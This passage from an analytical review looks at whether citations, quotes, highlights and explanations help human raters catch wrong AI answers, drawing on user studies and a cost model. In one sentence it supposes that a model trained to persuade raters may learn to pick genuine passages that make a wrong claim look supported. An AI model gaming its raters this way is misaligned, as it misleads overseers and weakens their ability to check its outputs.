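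A fifth model scored how well the citations supported each statement. The score, F1, combines precision, the share of cited blocks that contain anything relevant, with recall, which reflects how fully the blocks together support the statement. Wang and colleagues compared statements that cited similar amounts of text, so longer blocks couldn't score higher simply by including more. In all 16 combinations of model and amount of text, the highest-scoring blocks were longer than the shortest available, and in 12 they were four or eight sentences long. The best length raised the score by 2% to 97% over the shortest, with a median of 40%. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

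In one example, the evidence for a statement about a man named Alberic III was spread over three consecutive sentences. When the model had to cite single sentences, it cited the one with his name but left out those describing the relationship in question. With longer blocks, it cited all three.

The scoring method probably exaggerates the gain. Suppose a model cites eight neighboring sentences, three of which are relevant, and together they fully support the statement. They have a precision of 3/8 and an F1 of about 0.55 when scored as separate citations, and 1 on both measures when scored as a single block, even though the rater sees the same text. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which this effect doesn't change, usually fell when blocks became very long. That shows that very long blocks make citations worse, but not that single sentences do. However, recall peaked at eight-sentence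 blocks for the two largest models when they cited 16 to 31 sentences, so part of the loss with shorter blocks is probably real.

The precision figures still matter to raters. When models cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a statement, only 30% to 39% of those sentences were relevant. A rater would have to check about nine sentences, possibly from different parts of the document, and discard most of them, so sentence-level citation wouldn't reduce reading as intended.

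Wang and colleagues did not measure raters' time or accuracy, and they call the trade-off between the model's performance and the rater's convenience an open question. When they checked 200 statements themselves, their impression was that they often needed to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and that with blocks of 16 or more sentences, the main task was finding the relevant part.

The loss also seems to depend on how the system produces its citations. Wang's models wrote and cited in a single pass, while the system by Slobodkin and colleagues chose its spans first and then wrote from them. Raters found that system's short citations sufficient more often than citations of whole documents for long answers, but less often for summaries.

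The model could cite a paragraph of four to eight sentences, and a second step could highlight the most relevant sentence or phrase within it for the rater. The rater would start from the highlight and could read the neighboring sentences if it lacked a name or a qualifier. None of these studies tested that combination on raters.

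## When evidence raises confidence or acceptance without raising accuracy

Highlights and links often save raters time, but this helps little if raters work faster by accepting more answers. This shows up as higher accuracy on correct answers and lower accuracy on incorrect ones, a pattern that overall accuracy can hide.

Another warning sign is confidence that rises while accuracy stays the same, as happened with the links in the basketball reports. A small experiment can miss a real gain in accuracy, though, and some of the extra confidence may be in judgments that were right. Researchers can compare how much confidence rises on right and wrong judgments. If it rises equally on both, raters have become surer without getting better at recognizing when they are wrong.

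### Highlights and missed errors

The user study in *HoT* found that highlights helped students when the model's answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. HoT (Highlighted Chain of Thought) is a prompting method in which a language model marks the key facts in a question, then marks the same facts wherever its step-by-step answer uses them. The marks appear as colored highlights that link the answer to the question, not to an outside source.

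The researchers selected 120 highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, half of them correct, and made a copy of each without highlights. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, with a limit of two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Accuracy on right answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
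| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. Highlights cut the average time by 24%, but students missed 45% of wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without. Highlights led them to accept more answers, both right and wrong, and may also have made them slightly worse at telling the two apart. If the published spreads are standard deviations between students and the two groups were about the same size, the drop in accuracy on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .01), but the gain on right answers could easily be (p ≈ .4).

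A highlight shows that the model used a fact from the question, but not that it used the fact correctly. If the question asks how many pens are in 12 boxes of 8, the model might add the numbers instead of multiplying them. Both numbers will still match their highlights in the question, and a hurried student may take the match as a sign that the answer is correct.

The researchers argue that highlights would still improve accuracy on ordinary data sets, where most answers are right. They calculate that this holds when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, students would score 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without. But with highlights they would also accept 4.5 wrong answers per 100 instead of 2.8, and someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. The 75% threshold is close to those for AI verdicts and explanations in the two fact-checking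 experiments (74% and 70%), so in this respect the highlights were more like a verdict than a quote.

### Three routes to unearned confidence

Raters may gain unwarranted confidence because they don't open the source, because they read it but don't notice that it fails to support the claim, or because they take the presence of a citation as a sign of quality. Experimenters can distinguish these causes by recording what raters open and attaching some irrelevant sources. If raters open the source and still accept wrong answers, they are failing to notice that it doesn't support the claim. If irrelevant sources raise acceptance as much as relevant ones, raters are responding to the presence of a citation rather than the source's content.

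In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants still reported high satisfaction, even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

Putting the evidence inside the interface helps get people to look at it. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, most participants opened every document, and they named the evidence as the most useful information whether or not the AI was right. Participants who trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the evidence, while those who trusted it more used its explanations more. If people check because they doubt the AI, they will check least when a wrong answer looks right.

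In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether the presence of a citation alone raises trust. In March 2024, 303 people recruited on Prolific each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations per answer, shown as numerals that revealed a web address on hover. For some participants, the addresses came from a web search based on the answer. For others, software picked them at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

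Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so a single citation produced almost all of the increase. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 58% of the people who saw citations never checked any.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but this part of the result is uncertain. In their regression, trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so random citations raised trust by perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 points compared with no citations. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent. If those ratings were correlated at 0.2, the overall increase of 0.4 points would still be statistically significant, but the increase from random citations would not.

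When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than other participants trusted answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, p = .38). Checking was generally associated with lower trust, but this may be because skeptical people check more. Finding an irrelevant citation didn't measurably lower trust in the chatbot's later answers. The experiment shows that citations raise trust, but it can't show whether that trust was misplaced because the researchers did not record whether the answers were right.

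Raters who do read the evidence can still miss its shortcomings. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation of the invented language Lojban. Participants estimated how likely each option was to be right, then updated the estimate after seeing GPT-4's answer and again after about 20 minutes of online research. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. About half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

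Research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller than for right answers. Their final accuracy was 74% without the research questions and 73% with them (p = .19). Participants spent about 16 hours each on research and did no better than someone who accepted every answer, who would have scored 75%.

Participants' comments suggest a reason. Many became more confident when they found nothing that contradicted the model, which is sensible only if they would probably have found a contradiction in a wrong answer. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and a participant finds a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and for no right ones. When the participant finds nothing, the probability that the answer is right is:

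0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 83%

Confidence should therefore rise by only 8 points after an unsuccessful search. Average confidence across all wrong answers, including those where the participant finds the contradiction, should fall to 50%. In the experiment it rose, so participants either gave unsuccessful searches too much weight or initially trusted the model less than its record justified.

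On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

These participants found their own evidence, so the experiment doesn't test attached quotes directly. But a rater with a quote can make the same mistake, because a genuine passage that fits part of a claim and doesn't contradict the rest may seem to confirm the whole claim. A model trained to persuade raters may learn to choose such passages.

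### When sources reduced over-reliance

Evidence can also make people less likely to accept wrong answers. In the preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people each answered eight difficult two-option questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The AI gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
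|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Confidence (1 to 7), AI right | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), AI wrong | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Minutes per question, AI right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes per question, AI wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Sources raised accuracy by 6 points where the AI was right and by 10 points where it was wrong. Their effect on agreement with the AI differed significantly between the two cases (p = .002), so they helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants also spent half a minute longer on the AI's wrong answers when they had sources, perhaps because they tried to resolve a conflict between the answer and a linked page. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered accuracy by about 9 points where the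 AI was wrong and raised it by 6.5 where it was right.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy throughout. Participants who had only sources answered correctly 73% of the time when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong, yet their average confidence was nearly the same, at 5.50 and 5.43. Sources made them more accurate, but also more confident in the many answers they still got wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they had links but opened none, and about 20% if they had no links. More careful people may be more likely to click, so opening the link may not explain the whole difference. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a later paper on indicators of chatbot accuracy, cites this result as evidence that verifying sources helps but doesn't eliminate over-reliance.

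Participants were right more often when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself (30.3%) than when it was consistent (16.7%, p = .002). In one inconsistent explanation, Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's population, but the figures given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

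*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar benefit for claims about data. Each citation opened a small window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind the claim. In one crowdsourced experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either computer code or no explanation. The paper suggests that people found the window easier to understand than the code.

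### Evidence in ordinary conversations

Records of conversations show how people reply to evidence outside experiments, where nobody assigns them to see it or not. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 AI answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. A language model sorted the replies into accepting, checking (asking for support or confirmation) and challenging (disputing or correcting the answer).

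In the 368,644 exchanges where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of answers referred to an outside authority such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. References to authority were still about 16 times as common as addresses after allowing for false matches in the automatic search for such wording. However, the conversation records may have lost some sources. Among answers from the search engine Perplexity with citation-like wording, 40% had no saved source.

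Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. They questioned answers with links more often than answers without, which suggests that links do not merely reassure people. After adjustment for topic, platform and other differences, the odds of checking rather than accepting an answer were 1.73 times as high when it contained a web address, and the odds of challenging it were 1.86 times as high.

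This study is observational, so it can't show that links made users more critical. Chatbots may provide links mainly on subjects people tend to question anyway. The records also don't show whether users opened a source or the answer was right. Biswas and Lin count a reply as accepting if the user moves on without visible doubt, even though the user may have checked elsewhere. Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of answers.

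### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most clearly in whether the added material could contradict a wrong answer.

| | What people could use | How it could expose an error | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HoT* | Highlights on the question and answer | It added no new facts | Accuracy fell by 17 points |
| Kim and colleagues, explanations | Supporting details from the AI | Only by contradicting itself | Accuracy fell by 5 points |
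| Kim and colleagues, sources | Links to mostly accurate pages | By contradicting the answer | Accuracy rose by 10 points |
| *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* | Steps and results of the analysis | By showing a different result | People rated wrong claims as less accurate |
| Recchia and colleagues | Their own online research | By contradicting the answer, if they found and understood it | Confidence in the answer rose |

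Material that only restates or defends the AI's answer seems to be the riskiest. Explanations written to justify answers also raised acceptance in the study by Irons and colleagues, and raters in the DeepMind study over-relied on the model's verdicts. Independent material can help people notice an error, but only if they find and understand the relevant part.

How much evidence helps also depends on how accurate people are without it. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot had answered wrongly, and participants who saw only a wrong answer were right just 22% of the time. Almost any accurate information could have improved on that. The students in the highlighting study already had the full question and answer and caught 72% of errors without highlights, so highlights had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it.

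The choice of measure also affects whether a result looks harmful. Ding and colleagues measured only trust, and a rise in trust is appropriate if the answers are right. If Kim and colleagues had measured only confidence, they would have found that sources made people more confident when the AI was wrong, but would have missed the 10-point gain in accuracy.

None of these experiments attached quotes from an outside source, and quotes may work differently from links. Kim and colleagues found sources for wrong answers by asking an AI search engine why those answers were correct. The pages it returned were still real and mostly accurate. A participant who opened one could find the fact that contradicted the answer, but a rater shown only the sentence that best matched the answer might not see it.

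## How rater expertise and task difficulty change the effect

Researchers call raters "experts" and items "hard" in several different senses, and an attached quote doesn't help equally with all of them.

In an invented example, an AI answer states that patients with severe kidney disease should take half the usual dose of a drug, and the source is a 60-page treatment guideline. A rater checking this may have trouble finding the relevant line. They may also have trouble understanding it, for example if the guideline defines severe disease as a creatinine clearance below 30 and they don't know that this measures kidney function. Or they may have to combine information from two pages, one with the usual dose and one with the reduced dose. A well-chosen quote removes most of the work of finding the line, but it doesn't explain creatinine clearance, and it helps with combining the information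 only if it includes both doses.

Expertise can mean subject knowledge, practice at rating, or general reading skill. A kidney specialist understands the quoted line and may already know the dose. A practiced rater knows where to look and how strict to be on any subject. A skilled reader gets through the guideline quickly and notices qualifiers. Practice and reading skill can both make a quote less necessary. The gain from quotes disappeared among the practiced raters in the DeepMind study, and one fast reader in Bowman and colleagues' experiment did well without help despite the time limit. Subject knowledge could increase or reduce the gain, because a specialist needs the quote less but can get more out of it.

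### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of solving a problem or verifying the AI's answer against the risk of simply accepting that answer. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if:

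*q* × *d* × *B* > *k*

Here *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking reveals the error, *B* is the value of a right answer, and *k* is the time and effort that checking takes. Help from the AI reduces over-reliance if it lowers *k* or raises *d* enough to make checking worthwhile.

The researchers tested this account with mazes. Participants from Prolific had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, and an AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path always ran through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by tracing it.

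The first experiment, with 340 people, measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Adding a highlighted path to the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not measurably in the medium or small ones.

The evidence that difficulty changes the effect is weaker than this summary implies. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the path reduced over-reliance by 1.74 in large mazes (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), 0.92 in medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08) and 0.16 in small ones (−1.68 to 2.17). The estimates rise with difficulty, as the account predicts, but the interval for small mazes includes the effect estimated for large ones. None of the experiment's hypotheses directly compared the effects across maze sizes. Judging from the intervals, the difference between large and small mazes is about 1.6,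 with a margin of error of about 2.1. The benefit in large mazes is better established, because it recurred in a later experiment with 114 people.

Other experiments varied how much effort it took to use the explanation. When the AI gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), participants accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

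Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the error, checking is worth an average of 10 cents per maze with the higher bonus and 0.2 cents with the lower one.

### Testing the account on quotes

Several results with quotes and links fit this account. Snippets made it less work to check an answer about a long story, and Parrish and colleagues' judges became both faster and more accurate. With links, raters still have to open a page and search it, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link.

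Other results show that help that is quick to read doesn't always improve accuracy. Highlights made students faster in the *HoT* experiment, and AI explanations gave Irons and colleagues' participants the quickest judgments, but both groups missed more errors. The account can explain this only if it separates the time needed to read the help from how well the help reveals a mistake. An explanation written to defend an answer has no flaw as visible as a path crossing a wall, unless it contradicts itself, so *d* stays low however little time the explanation takes to read.

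Quotes fall between these cases. A quote that contradicts the answer makes the error as obvious as a path through a wall, but one that omits the contradicting line doesn't reveal the error. The apparent difference between simple and synthesized answers in Irons and colleagues' experiment also fits this pattern, since a few paragraphs are more likely to contain enough evidence to check a single fact than a whole list of facts.

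Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study did their own research on subjects such as surgery and contract law, yet became more confident in wrong answers. They probably struggled more because they didn't know enough to interpret the text than because they had too little of it, and a quote doesn't supply that knowledge.

Incentives have also given mixed results. In the DeepMind study, a bonus helped unaided raters on sentences the model got wrong, as the account predicts, but raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. The effort of checking therefore explains at most part of over-reliance. The most direct test would vary how hard the evidence is to find while keeping it equally easy to understand, but none of the quote experiments did this.

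### Reviewers who assess medical trials

Some professionals already use software that marks supporting text. Systematic reviewers, who combine all the research on a medical question, judge whether each trial's design could have distorted its results. They check, for instance, whether patients and staff knew who was receiving the treatment. They record a reason for each of these "risk-of-bias" judgments, usually a quotation from the article.

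RobotReviewer, which predates today's chatbots, suggests whether a clinical trial's risk of bias is low or "high/unclear" and highlights the sentences behind its suggestion. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019), Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues had 41 volunteers each assess four articles, two with the suggestions and two without. Two thirds had completed at least five systematic reviews.

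Reviewers averaged 755 seconds per article with the software and 824 without it, a reduction of 8%. The researchers' main estimate is a 25% reduction (95% confidence interval 8% to 38%), from a model of relative times that adjusts for each reviewer's usual speed and gives less weight to a few very long sessions. Some of the time was saved because the software had already marked the supporting text, which reviewers otherwise had to mark themselves. A project that doesn't ask raters to mark evidence would save less.

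The reviewers kept 301 of the software's 328 judgments (91%). They left 62% of the highlights unchanged, edited 35% and replaced 4%. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the researchers had no reference labels. Reviewers may have kept a judgment because it was right or because it was already filled in. About half the participants thought the system improved the quality of assessments, while one worried that highlights might distract reviewers from the rest of the paper.

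Arno and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments*, measured accuracy. For each trial, they randomly chose one of two reviewers to receive a form already filled in by RobotReviewer and gave the other a blank form. Seven of the fifteen review teams that joined finished the study, contributing 145 trials in total.

Assessments were accurate 88.8% of the time with the software and 90.2% without it. The researchers conclude that assistance was "noninferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin they would accept. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9.3 points to a gain of 6.5, so it includes losses that many teams would mind. The software saved 1.4 minutes per assessment, close to the 1.15-minute difference between the averages in Soboczenski and colleagues' study, but the interval runs from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes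 lost.

Experience made no clear difference in a smaller study at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. In *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022) observed six reviewers who assessed 26 trials after reading RobotReviewer's judgments. Reviewers with less than two years' experience and those with at least nine both made a median of one correction per trial (p = .49). With only six people, the study could easily have missed a difference, and the number of corrections doesn't show whose corrections were right.

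These reviewers accepted 83% of the software's judgments and 81% of one another's, but they still didn't want to change their standard procedure. The less experienced reviewers were generally more positive about the software.

All three studies paired quotes with a suggested verdict. In the DeepMind study, showing verdicts and reasoning had very different effects from showing quotes alone, so we can't attribute RobotReviewer's results to its highlights.

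### Physicians working with patient records

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested AI summaries on a task where the main difficulty is finding the evidence. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient's heart-failure history, using records that might contain hundreds of notes. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary that cited the supporting notes but didn't quote them verbatim.

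Physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it (p = .46). They answered 86.7% of questions correctly with it and 88.1% without it (p = .42). With about 30 completed questionnaires per condition, the margin of error on the time difference is roughly two minutes, so the summaries could have saved nearly three minutes or added about one. The abstract reports a more favorable result, 88.0% against 86.4%, but that compares questions physicians chose to answer from the summary with questions they answered from the record.

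Practice affected physicians' time much more than the summaries did. Physicians needed 12.50 minutes for their first patient and 8.57 for their last. The effect of the summary on time differed significantly between physicians (p = .015). Seven of the eight still said the summaries would save them time, so a team can't rely on professionals' impressions to measure the saving.

### Physicians who judge the citations themselves

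In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied 46 dermatology physicians working within their own field. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw the answer and sources given by CORA, an AI system. Before giving a final answer, they rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

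Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but we can't tell how much the citations contributed, because every physician saw them together with CORA's answer. Physicians also had a second chance at each question, which might have corrected a few slips on its own.

The most informative cases are those in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | Physician judged that a source supported CORA | Physician judged that no source did |
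|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk because physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. Their specialist knowledge did not always protect them from misleading evidence.

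But trusting apparent support was sensible. In these disagreements, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where the physician saw support and in 50 of 75 (67%) where the physician saw none. Physicians failed to adopt right advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 17 times, so they lost more correct answers by doubting CORA too much than by trusting it too much. The published counts imply that CORA was right on 644 of the 736 judgments, so a physician who always copied it would have scored 87.5%, about 5 points more than the physicians did with its help. This comparison treats all errors as equally serious, but in a clinic they may not be.

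The table also doesn't prove that physicians changed their minds because the sources appeared to support CORA's answer. Physicians who already find the answer plausible may read its sources more generously, so their ratings of the sources may partly reflect a decision they have already made. Randomly giving physicians supporting or irrelevant sources for the same answer would separate these explanations.

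### Specialists as judges of citations

Subject knowledge should matter most for deciding whether a source is good enough to rely on. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use. A quote helps a lay rater judge whether the source supports the claim. To judge whether the source is adequate, a rater has to know, for example, whether a study's design is sound and whether its patients resemble the patient in question.

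For *ExpertQA*, about 500 specialists in 32 fields rated AI answers to questions they had written themselves. All had formal training and at least three years' work experience. About 35% of medical claims and 31% of legal claims lacked complete support from their citations. The specialists also declined to call the source reliable for about 51% of medical claims. A lay rater who checked only whether the quote matched the claim would have missed these doubts about the source.

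Even with evidence, the specialists marked only just over half of the claims across all fields "definitely correct" and most of the rest probably correct. The researchers suggest that it is hard to judge facts confidently in a short time. Every answer came from a system designed to provide citations, so the results describe the quality of those citations, not their effect on the specialists' accuracy.

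Doctors also disagree about whether a source supports a medical statement. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), Wu, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of support with those of three US-licensed physicians. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus 88% of the time. The researchers add in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* that this was more often than the physicians agreed with one another. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2025 as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*.

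This doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than a doctor, because a consensus is easier to agree with than an individual. Suppose three doctors and a model are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes on yes-or-no judgments. Two doctors then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The doctors' majority is right 97.2% of the time, so the model agrees with it 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 88% of the time. The model matches the consensus more often than the doctors match one another, even though it is no more accurate than they are. A fair comparison would test each doctor against a consensus that excludes that doctor's vote.

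Two other recent medical papers do not measure clinicians' accuracy. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether 14 language models can support clinical claims with verbatim quotes, but it uses an automated procedure in place of a user to check them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomized experiment in which linking individual claims to guidelines raised clinicians' trust, but higher trust is not evidence that they judged more accurately.

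### Lay raters and professionals compared

| Study | Raters | Task and help | Baseline | Effect on accuracy | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Crowd workers | Story questions, with snippets for both answers | Story alone | +5.3 points on the main group | 15 seconds faster |
| Jain and colleagues | Crowd workers | Web claims, with search results and quotes | Own web research | +6 points at first, no significant gain after practice | Slower |
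| Irons and colleagues | Lay adults | Extracted entries, with three paragraphs | Whole article | −2.6 points, not significant | 13 seconds faster |
| Soboczenski and colleagues | Systematic reviewers | Risk of bias, with highlights and verdicts | Article alone | Not measured | 25% faster |
| Arno and colleagues | Systematic reviewers | Risk of bias, with a prefilled form | Blank form | −1.4 points, not significant | 1.4 minutes faster, inconclusive |
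| Verma and colleagues | Physicians | Patient history, with a referenced summary | Record alone | −1.4 points, not significant | 0.85 minutes faster, not significant |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology physicians | Exam questions, with an AI answer and sources | Own first answer | +11.8 points | Slower, because the help followed a first answer |

Each row reports a comparison within one study, and some influences on the effect have also been examined within single studies. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied maze size, and Irons and colleagues compared types of entry. Jain and colleagues observed the same pool of raters before and after practice, but didn't randomly assign the practice. Jardim and colleagues compared experience levels, but everyone saw the software's suggestions, so the comparison can't show whether novices gained more from them.

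None of these experiments gave the same items, with and without quotes, to both lay raters and professionals, so the two groups can only be compared across studies. The professionals also saw verdicts, summaries or complete answers, and they had different tasks and baselines. These differences, rather than expertise, could explain why quotes appear in the table to help crowd workers but do little for experts.

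Raters' accuracy without help may matter more than their profession. Arno and colleagues' reviewers were already right 90.2% of the time, so a 6-point gain would have required eliminating about 60% of their errors. The crowd workers in the DeepMind study were right 67.3% of the time without help, so the same gain eliminated 18% of their errors. The dermatologists started at 70.8%, so they also had much more room to improve than the reviewers.

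## Working out whether quotes are worth attaching

The value of attached quotes depends on how often the AI is right, how raters behave with and without quotes, and how much each kind of mistake costs. A team can work through the decision as follows:

1. Estimate *p*, the share of AI answers that are right, by having careful labelers check a random sample.
2. Have raters judge a test set with and without quotes. For each condition, record *h*, the share of right answers they accept, and *r*, the share of wrong answers they reject.
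3. Time every judgment, including the mistaken ones.
4. Put a price on a missed error and on a false rejection, meaning a right answer that a rater rejects.
5. Compare the total cost of each option, including no review at all.

The sample for estimating *p* must come from the answers that will reach raters. If software settles the easy cases first, the remaining answers may have a much higher error rate than the product's output as a whole. If 90% of 200 sampled answers are right, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

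### Overall accuracy and the break-even point

Raters' overall accuracy is:

accuracy = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

The first two rows below give the approximate rates calculated earlier from Irons and colleagues' published averages. The other rows show the results of applying the formula to those rates, and the last column is for a team that accepts every answer without reading it.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation | No review |
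|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (*h*) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected (*r*) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | 82.5% | 82.5% | 69.0% | 50% |
| Accuracy if 70% are right | 85.9% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 80% are right | 87.6% | 83.4% | 86.4% | 80% |
| Accuracy if 90% are right | 89.3% | 83.7% | 92.2% | 90% |

Raters' accuracy is 0.14 higher with explanations than with paragraphs when the answer is right, and 0.41 lower when it is wrong. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, overall accuracy is equal when 0.14*p* = 0.41(1 − *p*), or when *p* is about 74%. Above that share, raters are more accurate overall with explanations, even though they miss most errors.

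The last column shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. If 90% of answers are right, a team that reviews nothing scores higher than one whose raters read paragraphs or the whole article. Accuracy gives missed errors and false rejections equal weight, but few teams would consider them equally bad. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the share of right answers at which explanations and paragraphs do equally well rises from 74% to about 97%, ignoring differences in time.

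These figures also hold only if raters behave the same way whatever the share of wrong answers, but Irons and colleagues measured the rates only with 30% of answers wrong. A team should run its own test with a realistic share of wrong answers if it can collect enough judgments.

### Errors caught per hour

Some teams have more answers than their raters can check. For them, the number of errors raters catch per hour may matter more than the share they catch. It equals the number of judgments per hour multiplied by (1 − *p*) × *r*. With 90% of answers right, the rates and times from the same experiment give:

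| Per hour of judging | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 79 | 109 | 142 |
| Errors caught | 5.8 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| Errors missed | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Right answers rejected | 6.4 | 15.7 | 2.6 |

Raters catch the most errors per hour with paragraphs, by a wide margin, mainly because they work faster with them than with the article. Even if raters caught only 74% of errors with paragraphs, the same share as with the article, they would catch about 8 per hour. Raters work faster still with explanations, but they miss so many errors that the extra speed doesn't help.

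The published times cover only correct responses, so the true hourly figures could be different. Raters shown paragraphs would have to spend about 50 seconds per judgment, instead of 33, before raters shown the article caught as many errors per hour. The hourly figures also count only judging time. A session of 15 judgments took 17 minutes on average, including instructions and a questionnaire, while the judging times add up to only 6 to 11 minutes.

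Raters who are shown paragraphs also reject almost two right answers for every error they catch. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false rejection does.

### Putting a price on mistakes

The expected cost of one answer is:

cost = wage × time + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) × *M* + *p*(1 − *h*) × *R*

*M* is the cost of a missed error and *R* the cost of a false rejection. If someone rechecks rejected answers, *R* is mostly the cost of that person's time. If the team deletes them, *R* is the value of the lost answer. The table uses the $12 an hour that Irons and colleagues paid, assumes 90% of answers are right, and uses invented values for *M* and *R*.

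| Cost per 1,000 answers | No review | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = $0.50, *M* = $1 | $100 | $219 | $201 | $154 |
| *R* = $0.50, *M* = $5 | $500 | $323 | $277 | $394 |
| *R* = $2, *M* = $5 | $500 | $445 | $493 | $421 |
| *R* = $2, *M* = $10 | $1,000 | $575 | $588 | $721 |
| *R* = $2, *M* = $20 | $2,000 | $835 | $778 | $1,321 |

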